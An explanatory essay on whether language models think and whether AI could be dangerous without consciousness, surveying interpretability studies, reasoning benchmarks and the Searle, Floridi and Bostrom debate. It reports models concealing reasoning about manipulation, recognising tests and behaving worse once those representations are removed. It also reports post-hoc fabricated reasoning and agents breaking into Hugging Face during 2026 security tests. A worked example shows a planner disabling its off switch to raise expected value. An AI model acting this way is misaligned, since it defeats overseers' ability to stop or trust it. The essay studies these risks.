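The human brain does most of its work unconsciously. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of circuits that adjust your posture and breathing while you read. A plan to go shopping is different, because you can describe it, change it and reason with it. According to global workspace theory, which is influential in neuroscience, you can use information in these ways when it enters a shared space that many specialised parts of the brain can read from.

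Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. They measured how a small change to the network's state at a middle layer changes its state at the final layer, where the next word comes from:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the network's state, a list of numbers, at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h_final,t′ is its state at the final layer for the same token or a later one. The average runs over many positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying a middle-layer state by J_ℓ and passing the result through the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, these are words that the state generally makes the model more likely to output at some point, not just as the next word. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, and they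 call the part of the network's activity that it picks out the *J-space*.

In one example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, while the lens showed "thoughts" and "consciousness". The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the instruction nor the answer. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had registered a bug in some code, or that search results contained a hidden attempt to manipulate it, before it wrote about either.

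The researchers built the lens to find representations that the model could put into words, so the J-space has this property by design. They discovered that it also has four other properties that people associate with conscious access. The model can bring a concept into the J-space on instruction, reason with it, and use it for whatever task is at hand, and most of the network's activity stays outside the J-space. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently, parsed its input and drew many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do without writing anything down.

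This result suggests that each side of the debate is right about part of what a language model does. Much of the model's processing is fluent and automatic, as Floridi says all of it is, and this part keeps working without the J-space. A smaller part holds and combines intermediate results, and the model needs it to solve harder problems.

The lens only approximates what it measures. It finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Anthropic was also studying its own models, although it invited outside experts to comment. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces these experts, who include Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene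 and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers in May and June, and that the report changed partly in response. Their questions probably improved the report, but this kind of review doesn't replace having another laboratory repeat the experiments.

### When the puzzle gets longer

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) suspected that mathematics tests overstate the ability of language models because the models have already seen the problems. People did better on the 2025 edition of one American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, but the models did worse, as one would expect if their training data included the older problems. The researchers therefore used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder without changing the rules.

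One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. The researchers mostly compared pairs of closely related models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning. They analysed 25 attempts at each level of difficulty and allowed up to 64,000 tokens.

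On easy puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Written reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles got harder, though they had plenty of tokens left. On easy puzzles they often found the answer and then went on exploring wrong ones, and on hard ones they tended to stick with an early mistake. Even giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help.

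*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the experiment had measured something else. Its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, which is a reason to check the argument but not to ignore it. The main objection is that a model had to write out every move, so a long solution could defeat it even if it knew exactly what to do. Suppose a model needs ten tokens to write a move and gets each move right 99.9% of the time:

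| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

On these invented figures, accuracy collapses between eight and twelve disks, even though the model is equally good at every move. With fifteen disks, the answer wouldn't fit into 64,000 tokens. The *Comment* also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Apple used a boat for three in the larger versions, but six or more pairs can never get across in a boat that size, so a model that failed to solve those versions hadn't made a mistake.

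A steady rate of slips wouldn't explain Apple's finding that models write less reasoning as a puzzle gets longer. The *Comment* suggests that models have some awareness of their own limits, so they may stop when they can tell the full answer won't fit. If so, raising the length limit should make them continue for longer, whereas if they had simply lost track of the puzzle, it should make no difference.

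The *Comment* recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a short program that prints all the moves, so that a test can distinguish reasoning from the ability to type out a long answer. But programming textbooks have used the Tower of Hanoi for decades, so a model might produce a correct program from memory. A ten-line program can also solve the puzzle for any number of disks without error, and nobody believes that such a program thinks. Flawless execution of a long routine is therefore a poor test of thinking, and most people would fail it too. Apple did show that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at following a long procedure and poor at recovering from their own mistakes. This is evidence that they were bad at testing ideas, but not that they had no ideas.

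### Predicting planets without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a network that learns to predict orbits also discovers the law behind them.

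They trained a network with 109 million weights, of the same general type as a language model, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for ones no better than always guessing the average.) Then they trained it further on some examples of the gravitational force on planets, so that it could predict the force elsewhere. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had been using something like this law to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough.

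The network's predictions were poor. The researchers took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each set. The program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense, and three left out distance. The task was possible, because a simple method with access to the true positions and masses recovered Newton's law every time. The researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that nearly always named a legal move often got the position wrong when asked to reconstruct the board, but their wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one, so they had learned as much about the board as the training task required.

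This is a problem for Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view that intelligence is fundamentally prediction, because here nearly perfect prediction came without the law that explains it. The result is weaker evidence about chatbots, which are far larger and were trained on text about Newton. Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the orbits in five solar systems, with ten of the 450 forces filled in for each system, and asked it to supply the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the test was small, and the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces.

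In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the original failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. The tokens carried no information about which bins were adjacent, so the network had to learn during training that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Even after training, its internal map of space was so rough that it could hardly have computed a distance. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates and added a little noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors.

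What the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it encoded the force almost exactly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The network given 100 positions had learned Kepler's account, and the one given two had learned something close to Newton's. The Kepler network also predicted better, because a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a step-by-step calculation.

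This weakens the claim that such networks can't find physical laws, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. They tested whether a network *uses* the law on a new task, whereas Liu and colleagues showed only that the force can be read off the network's internal activity. Also, the researchers, rather than the network, decided that two positions were enough, because they already knew Newton's physics.

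Kepler found a real regularity in how planets move but lacked the explanation for it, and nobody says he got his results without thinking. Liu and colleagues describe the Kepler network as a mere curve-fitter, but finding only the ellipses doesn't show that a network failed to think. It shows that the network doesn't understand why planets move as they do.

### Defining a word and then misusing it

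Teachers often test understanding by asking for a definition, because a pupil who can explain what a metaphor is can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether the same is true of machines, using seven models and 32 concepts. The models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concept by classifying examples, producing their own or editing one to fit.

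The researchers measured how often models got such questions wrong after defining the concept correctly. If a model defined "metaphor" correctly and then got three out of ten questions about metaphors wrong, its *potemkin rate* for that concept would be 30%. They report high rates for every model and in every subject area.

This is the clearest behavioural evidence for Floridi's view, since a model that has learned how explanations usually go would be good at definitions and worse at everything else. It is also a problem for Chen and his colleagues, because here a test that works for people is much less informative about a language model.

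But a high failure rate shows a lack of understanding only if people who can define the concept do much better on the same questions. A student may know what a sonnet is and still write a bad one. The result also comes from models such as GPT-4o, which developers have since replaced several times. And it fits a view like Dennett's at least as well as Floridi's, because a model that uses a concept correctly only in some cases seems to partly understand it.

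### Can we trust the reasoning a model writes down?

Most leading models write text before they answer, often out of the user's sight, and this text can hold intermediate results, as scratch paper does. Writing it plainly helps them solve problems. The models Apple tested solved more puzzles of medium difficulty with it than without it, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on ARC-AGI-3 once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves.

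The text a model writes may not describe how it reached its answer. After Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had done so. Its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The model had learned to explain sums from people's explanations, which describe this method. It had learned to do sums separately, as training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right, and nothing in training made its explanations match its method.

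People also give wrong explanations of how they do things. Someone who catches a cricket ball, for example, may be confident but mistaken about how she did it. So a false account is a bad guide to the reasoning behind a result, but it doesn't show that no reasoning took place.

In another experiment, Claude wrote what looked like a calculation but had worked backwards from an answer it was given. The researchers asked it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand as 4. Claude can't compute such a cosine in its head. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it had got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the working changed to fit. When they used the square root of 64, which Claude does know, it always arrived at 8, whatever they suggested.

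This makes a model's written reasoning more trustworthy when the model can do the task than when it can't. Unfortunately, people most want to check the reasoning when they doubt the model. The evidence comes from only one small model on artificial problems, however, and Lindsey and colleagues knew roughly what they were looking for.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported that newer models also leave things out of what they write. In tests of how a model behaves when it could gain from misconduct, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" sometimes appeared in the J-space although the model wrote nothing of the kind. Sometimes the words were "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, some models behaved in harmful ways that they had not shown before, so the text alone had made them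 seem better behaved than they were.

Another of their experiments suggests a closer link between what a model would say and what it does. They trained a model to state certain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They didn't train its behaviour in any other way. It still behaved better when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space. Removing them undid most of the improvement. So the representations behind a model's reports about itself seem to play a part in its silent reasoning, even if the reports it writes are incomplete or false.

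### What "without thinking" can still mean

If "without thinking" means without any steps between the question and the answer, it is false of today's language models in at least some cases. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first identified the state as Texas and then answered Austin. When writing rhyming poetry, it picked a rhyme before it began the line. A dishwasher takes no such steps, so Floridi's original comparison of AI to a dishwasher fails for these systems, though it may hold for a chess program on a phone.

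If thinking means testing ideas, language models do it, but unreliably. Having both "rabbit" and "habit" ready for the end of a line is far from weighing evidence. But reasoning models do try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, and AI agents run their programs to see whether they work. The models Apple tested did this badly when puzzles got long, and the model in the cosine example appeared to check its work while preserving the answer it had been given.

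Floridi could accept all of this and say that he meant "without understanding". In his view, the Texas feature is one more pattern of numbers, and the model has no idea that Texas is a place. The experiments show that the feature connects Dallas to Austin as the idea of Texas would, and that replacing it has the effect that replacing the idea would have, but they can't settle whether the model understands. Dennett would say that understanding consists of a large enough collection of such abilities. On that view, the evidence shows a good deal about how far the understanding goes. Claude could apply addition to journals and star tables but couldn't accurately describe its own method, and the orbit network could predict where a planet would be next month but had learned nothing about the force that would take it there. Searle would say that no collection of abilities could ever amount to understanding,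 so none of these findings is evidence of it.

Finally, "without thinking" might mean without consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues say they found an analogue of *access consciousness*, which means only that information is available for reasoning, speech and action. They take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. They also list differences between Claude and the brain as global workspace theory describes it. Claude's signals pass through its layers in one direction for each token, whereas the brain's workspace sends them back and forth, and the researchers can't say whether concepts compete for entry as sharply as they do in a brain. Philosophers who believe that consciousness is nothing more than having such a workspace would want to know how much these differences matter. For those who believe it is something more, even a perfect match wouldn't settle the question, because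 every experiment on the J-space would come out the same whether or not Claude experiences anything.

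## Does a machine have to think to be dangerous by itself?

The experiments on Claude can't show whether it experiences anything. John Searle thought that whether people have reason to fear a superintelligence depends on whether it experiences anything. In October 2014, he reviewed Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. Bostrom had warned that machines far more capable than people might destroy us. Searle replied that computers would never do this on their own initiative. Floridi was just as unworried, but for a different reason.

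### Two reasons not to worry

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes the main passages of the review. Searle's argument runs roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence would be a danger by itself only if it had a real motive to harm people.
2. Nothing can have a real motive without being conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So no computer will set out to destroy us.

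Searle accepted that a machine can fly a plane or win at chess without being conscious. But he thought people need to fear a machine's malice only if that malice is real.

Floridi's argument is about what people can build. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022), he says that a superintelligence "could" appear only in the sense that you could be the first immortal human. In his view, both are logically possible, but neither is a realistic possibility in the way that an earthquake in Japan is. He says that current technology has the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros together still gives zero.

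The two arguments are compatible. Floridi conceded in 2015 that a superintelligence would be bad news if one appeared, and denied only that one would appear. Searle argued that even a superintelligent computer would not turn on people by itself.

Some of Floridi's critics also assumed that a dangerous machine must have a mind. The Next Web's *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016) attacked his complacency, arguing that technology might one day produce a machine that thinks for itself.

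### Behaviour without motives

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought that Searle had it backwards when he wrote that a machine's behaviour is irrelevant if its inner processes are wrong. Searle was writing there about building an artificial brain, and his claim may be good advice for that project. But a pedestrian has to worry about what a car does, and Hibbard noted that Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe.

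He also described a danger that involves no malice. Researchers call it *wireheading*, after experiments in which animals stimulated the reward centres of their own brains through implanted wires. A machine that acts to obtain approval might tamper with its own observations or with the people whose approval it seeks. For example, a program that scores a point for each satisfied customer could raise its score by making customers easier to satisfy.

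Searle could reply that a badly designed car causes accidents but doesn't rise up against anyone. If a car fails, its owner can switch it off. Bostrom worried about a machine that works very well and gets around the people who try to stop it. Anyone answering Searle therefore has to show that a machine can competently oppose people without real motives.

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström tries to show that a machine could be dangerous by itself without thinking, even if Searle's Chinese room argument is entirely correct. He points out that Searle allowed that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. People sometimes form a desire to hurt others, so the duplicate would contain something that produces the same behaviour, even if it isn't a real desire. Häggström calls this a "z-desire",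 after the zombies of philosophy, which behave like people but experience nothing.

His example is a chess program that adjusts its evaluation function by playing against itself. It may come to give a high value to positions with both rooks on the c-file, though no programmer told it to, and then tend to move its rooks there. Whether this is a real desire or only a z-desire makes no difference to whether the opponent loses.

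This is a convincing answer to Searle. Given what he had already conceded about behaviour, he can't use a computer's lack of real desires to rule out any particular action. He can conclude at most that a computer wouldn't harm people out of spite, greed or resentment.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes Searle as finding it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone in sight, but unrealistic to imagine computers setting out to do so by themselves. He left out the possibility that people give a machine a harmless goal, which it then pursues by harmful means that nobody intended. The chess example shows how a machine can find its own means to a goal, since the programmers gave the program the goal of winning and the program itself found the c-file as a way to do it.

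The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the risks of advanced AI. It thinks Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had a film plot in mind, in which machines become more human until they resent their makers. In Bostrom's scenario, machines only get better at planning and prediction, and eventually their best plans treat people as resources or competition. MIRI compares this with jets, which didn't have to become more like birds to fly well.

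### Any goal, but similar means

Bostrom defines a superintelligence only by what it can do. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote his remark that the definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. In an endnote, Bostrom added that, contrary to Searle, it could have true intentionality, but that this seemed irrelevant to his concerns.

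Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. The name refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph. If you plot intelligence on one and goals on the other, nearly every point describes a possible agent. For example, if a programmer reversed the scores in a strong chess engine, it would search just as thoroughly for ways to lose. Bostrom's examples are machines that count grains of sand or make as many paperclips as possible. A few combinations may be impossible, such as a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to be unintelligent.

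The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, so it would be true even if nearly every superintelligence people built were kind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* observes that one statement of the thesis reads much more naturally as a claim that great intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation, which is a far stronger claim that the thesis doesn't support.

Bostrom also distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. A medical student and someone who plans to sail round the world have different final goals, but both need money and need to stay alive. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable machines will likewise tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources, whatever their final goals, because these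 things help with almost any goal. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives", though a machine would arrive at them by calculation rather than feel them as urges like hunger.

In a reply that MIRI quotes, the AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote that the concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness." A decision is high-quality if its expected results score well on the objective people have given the machine. But people find it hard to include everything they care about in that objective, and Russell added that a system often pushes anything left out to an extreme value.

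Suppose a program runs a dye factory, and its objective is to produce as much dye as possible while using as little electricity as possible. Filtering the waste water takes 5% of the factory's electricity, and the objective doesn't include keeping the river clean. The program therefore scores best with the filter off, even though harming fish isn't part of its objective.

### The coffee and the off switch

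Müller and Cannon quote Russell's remark that a machine "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". This reasoning applies even to a simple planning program. For each plan, the program predicts the possible results, multiplies the value of each result (just a number in the program) by its probability, and adds up the products. It then carries out the plan with the highest total.

Suppose a planner gives a delivered cup of coffee a value of 1 and everything else 0. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It compares two plans:

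- Leave the switch alone and fetch the coffee: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
- Disable the switch and then fetch the coffee: 1 × 1 = 1.

The planner disables the switch because doing so raises the expected value by 0.1. The calculation involves no malice, fear or awareness, and the planner gives no value to survival. It would choose the same plan if coffee were worth 1,000. If supervisors switched the machine off half the time, disabling the switch would raise the expected value by 0.5 instead, so closer supervision would increase the gain from disabling it.

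The example assumes that the planner's model of the world includes the switch and what it does. A program that represents only a chessboard can't conclude that it should disable the switch, however well it plays. The example also assumes that the planner can disable the switch without penalty. If there is a chance q that somebody will catch it and shut it down for trying, the second plan is worth only 1 − q, which is worse than 0.9 once q exceeds 10%. Security that the planner can't get around could therefore prevent this.

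The planner also has to pick the plan with the highest value. If it accepted the first plan worth at least 0.85, it might leave the switch alone, although the other plan would qualify too.

Most importantly, only coffee counts. The programmers could subtract 0.2 for touching the switch, and the planner would then leave it alone. But it might lock the office door so that nobody could reach the switch, unless the programmers had penalized that too. In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it learns from what they do. Suppose the planner has learned that people press the switch only when a delivery would hurt someone, such as a child running down the corridor, and that they would value such a delivery at −5. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.9. Disabling it is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so the planner leaves it alone.

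Neither planner is conscious. One is safer because it has a better objective and better information about people. The example doesn't show that any existing system makes such a calculation. Nobody wrote the value of coffee into a language model's code, and working out what goals the model has, if any, is much harder than reading a formula.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise the best objection to all this, and it doesn't depend on consciousness. They set out the standard argument for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction, as follows:

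1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The argument would then be no better than this one: feathers are light, what is light can't be dark, so feathers can't be dark. In the first premise, they say, intelligence is *general*, the kind people have but much more of it. In the second, it is *instrumental*, meaning skill at finding the means to a given goal.

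They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders. A general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

If intelligence is instrumental in both premises, AlphaZero has superhuman intelligence of this kind, but it is harmless because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a dangerous chess computer that is told to maximise its performance and works out that it would do better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and perhaps no humans. To reach that conclusion, it has to consider everything that affects its chess, not only the moves.

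If intelligence is general in both premises, a machine that can look beyond the board should also be able to look beyond winning, as an adult playing chess with a child may decide to lose so that both enjoy the game. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Defenders of the standard argument expect it to realise that it can't win while it is off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to say that the machine can have the first two thoughts but not the third.

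They don't conclude that AI is safe. In their view, a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They also say that they may have made a mistake somewhere and that the risk is worth investigating. One of them asked readers to look for mistakes in a forum post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*

### Why a planner would keep a bad goal

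The coffee planner shows where the line might be. It looked beyond the corridor when it considered the switch, because the switch affected whether the coffee would arrive. Suppose it now considers giving up coffee and watering the office plants instead. It evaluates this plan like any other, by the expected number of delivered coffees, which is 1 if it keeps its goal and 0 if it changes it. So it keeps its goal, even though it was able to consider the alternative.

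Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, makes this reply with a machine that maximises paperclips. The machine would change its goal only in unusual situations, and he calls this tendency to keep its goal *goal integrity*. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it came across unless the first machine took up nature conservation, and offer to build and guard a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The first machine would agree because there would then be more paperclips. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

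The Go program could likewise consider the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility". But if "utility" means games won, the sentence is false when killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe a false sentence. Häggström compares the sentence to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. The program could also know that killing violates human morality without this affecting which moves it chooses, just as an atheist can know what the Ten Commandments forbid.

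This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, at least for a machine with a single fixed goal. It is less useful for judging whether anyone will build such a machine. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, Häggström replied that then its goal would never have been simply to maximise paperclips. That is true by definition, and Häggström acknowledges that relying on it is a bit circular.

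People often don't have one fixed goal, and language models, which learn from what people write, may not either. Müller and Cannon could be right that such a system would reconsider its goals, but it wouldn't necessarily choose better ones. Someone who can talk a system out of a bad plan may also be able to talk it into a worse one, as happens with people.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher who works on AI, thinks Müller and Cannon have misunderstood the orthogonality thesis. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, he points out that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their recommendations. A professor of ethics could likewise give excellent advice and never feel any inclination to follow it.

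The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that intelligence and moral sensitivity may be connected in practice. Psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits as well as moral ones, so learning about morality and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other. If so, a developer who trained a very capable system would tend to get a morally sensitive one, even though a capable system without moral sensitivity was possible.

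Dung answers that one would have to show that some abilities require particular goals. He sees some evidence against such a requirement in reinforcement learning (training by reward), where developers can choose almost any reward and the system becomes good at obtaining it. Programs that play video games have learned to move in circles forever because this collected points, although it made no sense as a way to play, and their skill didn't give them a better goal.

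These programs operate in limited environments, however. Dung himself says it is an open question whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever reward they used. If they couldn't, capable systems would have a narrower range of goals than the thesis suggests. This argument is the most promising way left to defend Müller and Cannon's conclusion, and experiments could help settle whether it is right.

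### Could moral truth restrain a machine?

A machine might also reject a bad goal because the goal really is bad. For this to happen, according to Häggström, there would have to be objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and discovering them would have to make it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't claim to have refuted it.

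Many philosophers accept parts of it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards *internalism*, roughly the view that you can't sincerely judge that you ought to do something without being motivated to do it.

Dung argues that internalism offers no protection, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist could accept that this had happened and say that the machine had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

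Even if morality is objective, it might not favour people. Bostrom considered the possibility that only pleasure has value. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever produced the most pleasure. So moral truth would protect people only if the whole Tall Order held and morality also required our survival.

### Abilities instead of intelligence

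In his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoids the dispute about the two senses of intelligence by describing the systems that worry him in terms of three abilities. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. That model is fairly accurate about what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

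A machine can have all the abilities in this list without excelling in virtually all domains, so it doesn't follow by definition that it would excel at ethics. Müller and Cannon can still ask whether such a machine would question its goals, but its builders would have to examine it to find out.

Dung has made a similar list for agency. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes it along five dimensions, so one system can have more agency than another in some respects and less in others:

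| Dimension | What it covers | Why it matters for seeking power |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aiming for certain states in many situations and maintaining them against disturbance | A system that aims at nothing won't systematically gather power. |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and relying on what it has learned | If the system needs prompting, people can stop prompting it. |
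| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person in between | If people carry out its suggestions, they can refuse. |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over a long period | Taking power from people would probably require many steps. |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that it can examine, endorse or reject | Unclear. It might make a system less predictable, or let it give up a dangerous goal. |

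Dung's account fills a gap in Floridi's theory, which has no term for what distinguishes an AI agent from a self-adjusting thermostat. For Dung, the two differ greatly in planning and in how they pursue goals. None of the five dimensions includes consciousness by definition, though Dung leaves open whether the highest degrees of agency require it. Intentionality, the dimension closest to what Floridi and Searle say machines lack, is the only one whose effect on danger Dung can't predict. A machine could therefore score high on every dimension that clearly makes it more dangerous without ever examining its reasons.

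Dung thought the chatbots of his time were mostly tools, which couldn't keep gathering resources by themselves. They could still help one group of people harm another, or cause harm by deceiving people who act on what the chatbots write.

AI agents need far fewer prompts, and they can change files or send messages themselves. Companies have thus increased autonomy and efficacy, the two dimensions where low levels did most to keep a person in control. The incidents of 2026 give some evidence of what can happen as a result. Dung notes strong financial and scientific incentives to keep increasing both autonomy and efficacy.

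### What the two sides disagree about

Searle's argument doesn't establish that computers are safe, even if he is right about consciousness. Floridi needs a longer argument than the one he gives, which might go like this:

1. To take control from people, a machine would have to plan flexibly and far ahead, in surroundings that nobody had prepared for it.
2. Nothing can plan like that without understanding.
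3. No digital computer understands anything.
4. So no digital computer will take control from people.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people on either side would reject the first. Searle couldn't use this argument, because he allowed that a computer might reproduce all of a person's outward behaviour. Floridi has a reason to accept the second premise, because his theory of enveloping implies that a machine without understanding will struggle outside the setting people have made for it. Müller and Cannon are also inclined to think that superhuman skill at reaching goals would require understanding the world and other agents.

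But Floridi also holds that agency has "irreversibly and successfully divorced intelligence". If machines can do more and more without intelligence, he has to explain why long-range planning would be an exception. When a machine plans successfully in unfamiliar surroundings, either such planning doesn't require understanding or the machine has some understanding. The second premise is false in the first case and the third premise is false in the other, so the argument gives no reassurance either way. Floridi says his disagreement with anyone who calls data processing "thinking" is merely linguistic. He may be right, but what we call the processing doesn't affect how safe a machine is.

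The evidence so far is of small-scale planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme and GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games, but nobody was trying to stop them. Outwitting people who notice and fight back would be much harder. The second premise may still be true for planning against that kind of resistance.

The other disagreement is about how likely such machines are. Floridi asked what in computer science makes a superintelligence even remotely plausible, which is a fair question. In 2022 he called the Turing test a very low bar that no AI had cleared, but GPT-4.5 has since passed it.

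He also argued that nobody knows how to begin building true AI, partly because we understand little about the brain. But developers trained language models without first understanding how they would answer questions, so not knowing how something would work is weak evidence that people won't build it.

This is not evidence that researchers will build such a machine soon. MIRI compared predictions about AI with predictions about flight in 1850, when people knew of many failed attempts but couldn't have said with confidence that success was centuries away. A 2013 survey asked the most-cited AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. Bostrom thought these answers gave too little weight to later dates. Brooks expected that in thirty years, with spectacular luck, AI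 might have the intentionality of a lizard.

Even if capable planners are likely, dangerous ones may not be, because we can't infer from the orthogonality thesis which goals developers will actually produce. Häggström puts the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale within a hundred years at about 10%, and says this is a subjective estimate. Floridi rejects the argument that it is better to be safe than sorry, which he says would also justify carrying a wooden stake in case of vampires. This is a good objection to arguments from mere possibility, but it doesn't address the fact that companies are already selling AI agents and trying to make them plan further ahead. Dung concludes that the risk is significant if a superintelligence is likely and if giving it harmless goals is very difficult, and he calls both of these strong assumptions.

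## What do the AI agent incidents of 2026 show?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government each disclosed that AI agents had attacked companies or people that nobody meant them to attack. All of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which researchers tell a model to break into a computer system to measure its skill. Researchers often switch off safeguards that the public version has. We therefore can't infer from the incidents how often the same models would attack unintended targets in ordinary work.

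### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let three outside researchers study the agents' logs. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the fullest account of what the agents did.

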